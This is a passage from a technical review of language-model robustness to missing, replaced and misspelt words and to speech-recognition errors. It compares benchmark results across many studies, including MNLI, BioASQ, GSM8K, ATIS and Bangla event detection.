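The most direct test uses 368 sentence pairs that no model can have seen. The premises come mostly from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for them in two styles. In the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's instructions to its annotators and imitated its examples. In the cue-free style, they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those on which the human and intended labels agreed: 168 in the MNLI style, 148 in the cue-free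 style, and 52 that came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and none of the cue-free ones.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
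| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep slightly more of their score (R) on the MNLI-style pairs than on MNLI itself, so having seen MNLI can't explain why their scores hold up. When only nouns and verbs are left, all seven models tested this way keep more of their score on MNLI. If the cue-free MNLI-style pairs were simply harder, the models should have done worse on them in both conditions.

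The gap between the two styles has a standard error of roughly 8 points for each model, so a gap like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 53 against 49, means little by itself. The evidence is that the models agree, but they were all tested on the same pairs, so any peculiarity in those pairs could affect all the results. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, most pairs have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

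Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models keep their scores on familiar entailment benchmarks because of shortcuts in the data, so the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. They don't rule out that the cloud models memorised parts of MNLI, since nobody outside the companies knows their training data. They used one prompt per task, and the absolute figures could change with another. They also tested the cloud models on a sample of 2,000 MNLI pairs and worked only in English. Every model scored above 93% on intact cue-free pairs, so the models can draw these inferences properly, but a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether they did.

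### Answering from knowledge when the evidence is gone

Shortcuts are not the only possible cause of high retention. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with passages from research papers that contain the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages for 1,519 yes/no questions and left the questions intact. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions offers no obvious shortcut.

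They scored this test by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", which matters because most of the models answered "yes" increasingly often as the evidence got worse. The table gives the range of R over five models, computed from AUC for both datasets.

| What remains of the evidence | MNLI | BioASQ |
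|---|---|---|
| No evidence at all | 26–51 | 64–89 |
| Everything but the nouns | 55–79 | 88–98 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 38–47 | 83–96 |

The models kept most of their score even without a passage, presumably because they had already learned the biology. This makes R a poor measure of how well they read damaged text. GPT-4o kept 98% of its score with the nouns removed from the passage and 89% with no passage at all, so the damaged passages can account for only 9 percentage points.

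If the name of a drug is missing from a patient's notes, a model can't recover it from its training and might well give the usual answer for such patients. A user who tests the model only on general medical questions could easily miss this problem and conclude that missing words do no harm.

### Commercial models and prompts with missing or replaced words

Some users deliberately drop words from their prompts, in a style known as "caveman", because providers charge by the token. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested this on eight models with a tagger that strips prompts of more and more word classes. It provides the closest parallel to the word-class experiments outside entailment. These are accuracies on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage:

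| Words left in the prompt | GPT-5.4, GSM8K | GPT-4o, GSM8K | GPT-4o, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8 | 89.8 | 81.5 |
| All but function words | 82.8 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 41.5 | 22.1 | 35.7 |
| Nouns and numbers | 18.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

(The paper's list of model versions gives the August 2025 release of GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.4, so the exact model is uncertain.)

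The function words removed in the second row are mainly determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs such as "can", but not the word "not". The modest loss is consistent with the small effect of removing determiners on MNLI and ANLI. The losses in the lower rows are steep, as expected for problems in which "gave away" and "received" lead to different answers. GSM8K answers are numbers that can't be guessed from the style of the question, so the dataset leaves little room for the kind of shortcut found in MNLI.

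GPT-4o scored 5.7% on BoolQ, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because Adeyemi and colleagues let the models answer freely and had a program look for the answer in the text. A reply without a clear "yes" or "no" counts as wrong, even if it points out that the prompt makes no sense. In the entailment study, models must choose between labels, so they get some senseless items right by luck. Neither scoring method gives credit for recognising unusable input, and the same behaviour can score near chance under one method and far below it under the other.

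Other features of the scoring also make the declines hard to interpret. The limit on the length of a reply fell from 400 tokens for intact prompts to 150 for nouns and numbers, which may have cut off some calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 36% on intact GSM8K problems with a neutral prompt but 97% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed answer format. Its score with the neutral prompt then *rose* to 41% without function words. The Claude results therefore say little about missing words. (Dropping function words didn't even save money on three of the four commercial models, because they wrote longer replies.)

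In the word-class experiments, it is often unclear whether a damaged text still has a right answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Brittlebench* by making only changes that keep the information needed to answer. They deleted stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from six multiple-choice benchmarks on knowledge and reasoning. In a separate test, they used GPT-4o to replace words in the questions with equivalents.

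| Model | Intact | Stop words deleted | Words replaced by equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 37.3 | 46.2 |

To check that the questions were still answerable, three experts judged samples of the most damaging word-level changes, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 more. GPT-5 found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. If so, the losses from deleting stop words reflect a real weakness in the models. The same can't be said of most losses in the word-class experiments. The check may be too generous, because the judges saw each damaged question next to its original, which makes a missing word easy to overlook.

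Replacing words did no harm to Claude Opus 4.5 and very little to most of the other models. Moradi and Samwald had reported losses of up to 25 points when they replaced words with dictionary synonyms in tests of BERT-era models. The newer models are much stronger, but the replacements also fit the sentence better because they came from a language model instead of a dictionary lookup. For imputation, this means that a filling that keeps the meaning seems to do little harm even if it isn't the original word. GPT-5 was the exception, losing nearly 5 points. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less robust than it normally is.

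As in the OLMo comparison, larger models were not reliably more robust on these benchmarks. Deleting stop words lowered the score of the 8-billion-weight Llama by 6 points and that of the 70-billion-weight one by 7. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that the relation between size and robustness to rewording depends on the task. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the prompt lowered accuracy by 7% in GPT-5-nano, a small model, and by 22% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

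Reasoning before answering has not reliably protected models either. Romanou and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from typing errors, deleted stop words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 lost more from typing errors alone with reasoning (15 points) than without it (9 points). These results make it less likely that reasoning alone explains why Grok 4.7 did comparatively well on ANLI without nouns. However, the damage in these tests was mild and left the questions answerable, and reasoning might help more when a model has to work out what the missing words were.

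## Errors from speech recognition, scanning and typing

In most of the experiments so far, a program damaged the text by a simple rule, such as masking every word with the same probability or deleting all the nouns. When speech recognisers, scanners and typists make errors, they usually replace a word with something incorrect. These errors affect some words far more often than others and are not marked in the text.

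### Which words go wrong

A speech recogniser picks the most probable words for the sounds in a recording, so its errors tend to sound like what the speaker said. Researchers count the errors by aligning its transcript with one made by a person. The word error rate is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Warped Language Models for Noise Robust Language Understanding*, Namazifar, Tur and Hakkani-Tür (2020) measured 15.9 errors per 100 words on the test recordings of ATIS, a collection of spoken questions about flights. These were made up of 11.5 substitutions, 2.9 insertions and 1.5 deletions, so experiments that only delete words imitate fewer than a tenth of these errors.

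The mix of speech recognition errors changes with the recording conditions. In the simulated classroom recordings of *SimClass* (2025), louder background noise mostly added substitutions and insertions, while deletions hardly changed.

Newer recognisers still make many errors in ordinary conversation. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) studied recordings of 13 young men with regional British accents. The recordings were clear, but about 10% of the transcript was wrong. The recogniser often replaced verbs and names, and most substitutions changed the meaning. For example, "music or radio" became "music already". In 69 places, the researchers could not make out the words. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking the gap.

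The word error rate does not measure whether errors change the meaning. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, "I was at home" could become "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". All three have an error rate of 25%, but only "I was home" keeps the meaning.

Errors in names are particularly hard to repair from context. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 28.9% for 500 recordings of Nigerian-accented English. In 52% of the recordings that contained names, at least one name was wrong. Names may not be at greater risk than other words, though. If every word had a 28.9% risk of error, a recording with two words that belong to names would have at least one of them wrong 49% of the time. The median error rate was 22%, which suggests that errors were concentrated in some of the recordings.

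Scanning software confuses characters with similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m", and may join two words if it misses the space between them. A stain or crease can damage several neighbouring words, which also removes the context needed to repair them. When 10% of words go missing independently, both neighbours of a missing word survive 81% of the time, but when a stain covers three words in a row, the middle one has no intact neighbour.

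Typists hit wrong keys and also misspell words they don't know how to write. For *NoiseQA* (2021), Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues asked three people to retype questions without seeing what they were typing. These people mistyped about 7% of the words, and half of the questions had at least one wrong character. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German. They traced 34% to the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% to missing letters.

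Typing errors are also more common in longer words. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulate this with a program that selects words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so "compelling" is 2.2 times as likely to get a typo as "an". Such errors are not at random in Rubin's sense, and they tend to affect informative words, since the most common function words are short.

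### How one wrong letter becomes several wrong tokens

To split a word that is not in its vocabulary, BERT's tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of "nature" misspelt as "natuee":

1. "Nature" is in the vocabulary, so the correct spelling is a single token.
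2. "Natuee" is not, and its longest known beginning is "nat".
3. The longest known piece at the start of the remaining "uee" is "ue", which leaves "e".
4. BERT receives "nat", "ue" and "e", with marks on the last two to show that they continue a word.

One wrong letter replaced a correct token with three wrong ones and moved every later token two positions along. In the full example, "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature", four wrong letters damage four of the 12 words, and 8 of the resulting 17 tokens are wrong. One wrong token, "rat" from the misspelling "rathee", is a real word with a misleading meaning.

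Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters with their neighbours on the keyboard, in both the training and the test data. With 5% of characters wrong, BERT's F1 on SST-2 fell from 0.89 to 0.80, and its correlation on STS-B fell from 0.89 to 0.75. With 10% wrong, the scores were 0.70 and 0.65. The share of words containing errors is much higher than the share of wrong characters. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of five-letter words contain an error, and at 10%, 41% do.

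With 10% of characters wrong, replacing every unrecognised word with the unknown-word token lowered the STS-B score from 0.65 to 0.41, so the broken pieces of misspelt words seem to preserve some useful information. However, it also replaced correctly spelt rare words, and it lowered the score on clean text to 0.69.

How much of a misspelt word's meaning survives depends on which of its tokens remain intact. In *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) compared BERT's vectors for correctly spelt adjectives with those for the same adjectives containing typing slips or repeated letters, such as "amazinggg". They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also tested whether a classifier that recognised an adjective as positive or negative still did so when the word was misspelt.

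| Effect on the word's tokens | Share of typing slips | Similarity to the correct word | Sentiment still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word was a single token, now lost | 36% | 0.29 | 56% |
| The word had several tokens, all lost | 14% | 0.41 | 65% |
| Some of its tokens survive | 49% | 0.58 | 80% |
| All survive, with extra tokens added | – | 0.69 | 91% |

Half of the typing slips left none of the original tokens. A familiar adjective that loses its token is less similar to its correct form than the unrelated word "the" is, which had a similarity of 0.69 to a correct adjective. The classifier does little better than guessing on these misspelled adjectives. Li and colleagues tested words on their own, and the rest of a sentence would often help.

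Typing errors hurt a model largely because the misspelled words are unfamiliar to it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, put the inner letters of every longer word in Wikipedia into alphabetical order, so that "should" became "shloud". They then built a new vocabulary and trained a small BERT on the scrambled text. It averaged 67.5 on GLUE, compared with 71.2 for a model trained equally long on normal text. With four times as much training, the scrambled-text model reached 70.9. It could learn "shloud" as a word because the spelling was always the same. Typists can misspell "nature" in dozens of ways, and each is too rare for a model to learn separately.

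Large language models are less affected when words are split into unusual tokens. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models correctly spelt mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. For large models, the wrong letters in a misspelt word may therefore matter more than how the tokenizer splits it.

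### Artificial and natural errors on the same models

Few researchers have tested artificial and natural errors on the same models and task. Ravichander and colleagues did so with 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. They introduced errors into the questions but not the passages, and tested BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of an older network called BiDAF.

The artificial speech errors came from Google's recogniser transcribing questions read aloud by a computer voice, and the natural ones came from three people reading the questions. The artificial typos mostly replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours, and the natural ones came from the retyping exercise. The table gives the loss in F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

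| Model | F1 on clean questions | Computer voice | Human voices | Artificial typos | Natural typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.4 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 7.6 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| *Word error rate* | – | 17% | 31% | 24% | 7% |

The models ranked in nearly the same order by loss with artificial errors as with real ones. The order was identical for computer and human voices, and with typos only BERT and BiDAF with ELMo swapped places. This is useful because BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on clean questions, but RoBERTa was already four points ahead with the computer voice. However, with only four models, two random orders would match completely one time in 24.

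The artificial errors did not predict the size of the loss well. On average, the models lost 2.6 times as many points with human voices as with the computer voice, and 4.6 times as many with artificial typos as with natural ones. Different error rates explain much of these gaps, but not all. The human recordings had 1.8 times as many wrong words as the computer ones, so each wrong word in them also seems to have lowered scores more.

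Some of the loss came from missing punctuation rather than wrong words. Speech recognisers typically leave out punctuation, and removing it from clean questions lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points, which could account for two thirds of BERT's loss with the computer voice. In a sample of 50 questions that BERT could no longer answer when people read them aloud, 14% were transcribed correctly apart from punctuation, 28% had become meaningless, and 22% had lost a name or gained a false one. In one question about American football, the recogniser turned "Panthers" into "Santa's".

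**Tests with synthetic speech underestimate recognition errors.** For Nigerian-accented English, the word error rate was 17.1% with a synthetic voice and 28.9% with real speakers, although the two spoke different sentences. *CANDOR* (2026) reports a larger gap for dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control. The same recogniser got 4.7% of characters wrong in synthetic Mandarin speech and 33.7% in recordings of real patients.

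Such a gap can also change the conclusion of an experiment. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested language models that correct transcripts without access to the recording. On synthetic speech, one method made the transcripts 2.8 points worse overall, but it had no clear effect on natural speech. The recogniser had already transcribed 65% of the synthetic recordings perfectly, so a corrector could do little except introduce errors.

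Natural errors can do more harm than artificial ones at the same error rate. In Sun and Jiang's denoising experiments, natural noise lowered RoBERTa's score on MRPC almost four times as much as artificial noise in the same share of words.

**Typos that look natural may still be too easy.** Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small generative model, with three kinds of typos: changes to random letters, typos simulated from keyboard layouts, and real edits from the history of Wikipedia. These are its average scores on five tasks in up to four languages:

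| Typos per 100 words | Random letters | Simulated keyboard typos | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| 40 | 40.3 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| 70 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 32.2 |

(The average combines accuracies with a translation score, so it is only a rough summary.)

English-speaking participants judged 10 of 15 sentences with keyboard typos to be natural, but only 5 of 15 with random letters. Even so, the keyboard typos did less harm than the real edits at every typo rate, and at 70 typos per 100 words the random letters came much closer to the harm done by the real edits. The paper says the effect of keyboard typos lies between those of random letters and real edits, but these averages do not support that.

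With 70 typos per 100 words, the model solved 39% of the mathematics problems with keyboard typos and 16% with Wikipedia edits, partly because the keyboard program leaves numbers unchanged. The Wikipedia edits are an imperfect standard, since some replace a word with one of a different meaning. The researchers also inserted them into new sentences, and Ravichander and colleagues classify misspellings used this way as artificial.

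None of these comparisons used scanned text. *ASR-GLUE* (2021) would allow a closer comparison between speech errors and the masking experiments. It contains recordings of six speakers reading test sentences from six language-understanding tasks, including sentiment analysis and entailment, at three levels of background noise.

### Encoders and generative models on noisy text

Artificial typos may also be a poor guide to how models rank on transcribed speech. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) studied event detection in Bangla news, where a model finds the word that reports an event and assigns it one of 40 types. They trained models on clean newspaper sentences and tested them on other clean sentences, those sentences with simulated typos in 10% to 40% of the words, and automatic transcripts of television news. They then repeated the tests with transcripts added to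 the training data.

BanglaBERT and the multilingual XLM-R are encoders, while Gemma and Llama generate their answers as text. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the event types.

| Model | Clean | Speech | Typos | Speech, trained on both | Typos, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT large | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R large | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
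| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

After training on clean text, BanglaBERT large lost an average of 14.6 points on the two kinds of noisy text, and Llama lost 2.7. Sijan and colleagues conclude that generative models are much more robust. But Llama scored 11 points lower than BanglaBERT large on clean text, and BanglaBERT still scored higher on speech. XLM-R had the highest score on both typos and clean text. For someone choosing a model for noisy text, its score on that text matters more than the size of the drop.

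XLM-R scored 11 points higher than BanglaBERT on text with typos but slightly lower on speech transcripts. A developer who tested only with typos would have wrongly expected XLM-R to do better on transcripts.

Recognition errors explain only part of the losses on speech, because the transcripts also contain different sentences from the newspaper test and more colloquial language. The typo results are easier to interpret, since the sentences are otherwise the same. With typos in 40% of the words, the larger generative models were better than the encoders at finding an event word that was itself misspelt. When only the surrounding words had typos, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

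Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 generative models 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to assign each request to one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm, without any training on the task. Random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points among the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text.

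Accuracy on clean text did not predict how much accuracy a model lost to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but fell 11.7 points to 60.1% with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least, falling from 62.4% to 61.1%, so it was only one point more accurate than Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the damaged text. Ganesh and colleagues used only one random set of typos and did not check whether natural typos would give the same ranking.

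Zhao and colleagues tested 18 generative models from three families with their simulated keyboard typos. With 10 typos per 100 words, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. OLMo showed a similar trend, but the largest and smallest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. The effect also depended on the language. Averaged over the Gemma models, scores fell by 12% in Russian and rose slightly in English. A test in English alone could therefore make a multilingual model look more robust than it is.

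### Training on noisy text

Adding speech transcripts to the training data raised BanglaBERT's score on speech by 11 points, to the level of its score on clean text. Its score on typos rose by only 2 points. The transcripts contain spoken language and the recogniser's errors, but few of the letter-level mistakes that typists make. Gemma and Llama improved on clean text as well as on speech and typos, so they probably benefited from having more training data in general.

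The ATIS flight questions are a cleaner test because each question has both a human and an automatic transcript. Namazifar and colleagues trained BERT to identify the purpose of a question and details such as cities and dates. The last column shows how often BERT got both the purpose and all the details right.

| Training text | Test text | Purpose correct | F1 for details | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
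| Human transcripts | Human transcripts | 97.8% | 93.4 | 83.2% |
| Human transcripts | Automatic transcripts | 93.7% | 83.1 | 58.3% |
| Automatic transcripts | Automatic transcripts | 95.3% | 87.4 | 67.9% |

Recognition errors affected the details much more than the purpose, which is often clear from a few words. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks in Persian. Translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse as transcription errors increased, while multiple-choice reasoning changed little.

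Training on automatic transcripts recovered 9.6 of the 24.9 points that BERT lost in the last column. Namazifar and colleagues also tried a more general remedy, called a warped language model. During pretraining, they inserted and dropped random words in addition to using BERT's usual masks and replacements. After fine-tuning on human transcripts, this model got everything right in 59.6% of the automatic transcripts, 1.3 points more than BERT, which is a much smaller gain than the one from training on real errors.

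Even artificial noise designed to resemble speech errors does not always help. Constantin, Niehues and Waibel (2019), in *Incremental processing of noisy user utterances in the spoken language understanding task*, also used ATIS. Their program replaced words with similar-sounding ones, damaged short words more often, and made substitutions five times as likely as insertions or deletions. They trained some models on complete questions and others on every possible beginning of each question as well. These are the F1 scores on complete automatic transcripts:

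| Training text | Complete questions | Beginnings added |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Human transcripts with artificial noise | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| Automatic transcripts | 87.1 | 84.6 |

The artificial noise lowered the score by 2 points in one setup and raised it by 2 in the other. Real transcripts gave the best result in both. The artificial noise may have done worse partly because the program tended to damage short words, while the newer recogniser in Harrington and colleagues' study often got verbs and names wrong.

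Belinkov and Bisk found that machine translation models trained only on artificial spelling errors did poorly on natural ones. Their artificial errors did not include the two most common natural types in their German sample, sound-based misspellings and missing letters. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a different set of artificial errors and reports the improvement its title describes. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve on text with natural errors and still translate it badly.

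Spelling correctors can fix many more real errors when the noise in their training data resembles those errors. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) compared two correctors that differed only in their training typos, which either followed the patterns of real search queries or were uniformly random. The corrector trained on realistic typos fixed 56.8% of real search typos, compared with 43.7% for the other. It also left slightly fewer correct queries unchanged (96.1%, compared with 96.8%).

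For speech, developers can take the errors from the recogniser itself. *PRoDeliberation* (2024) describes running a recogniser on recordings with known transcripts and listing the words it confuses. During training, a program randomly replaces words with their listed confusions. *Hallucination of speech recognition errors with sequence to sequence learning* (2021) uses a neural network that takes a typed sentence and predicts what a recogniser might output if it were spoken. This can produce errors that span several words, such as "some of us" for "summer's", which a list of single-word confusions would miss. Both methods work best with recordings from the people who will use the system, because a recogniser makes different errors with different accents.
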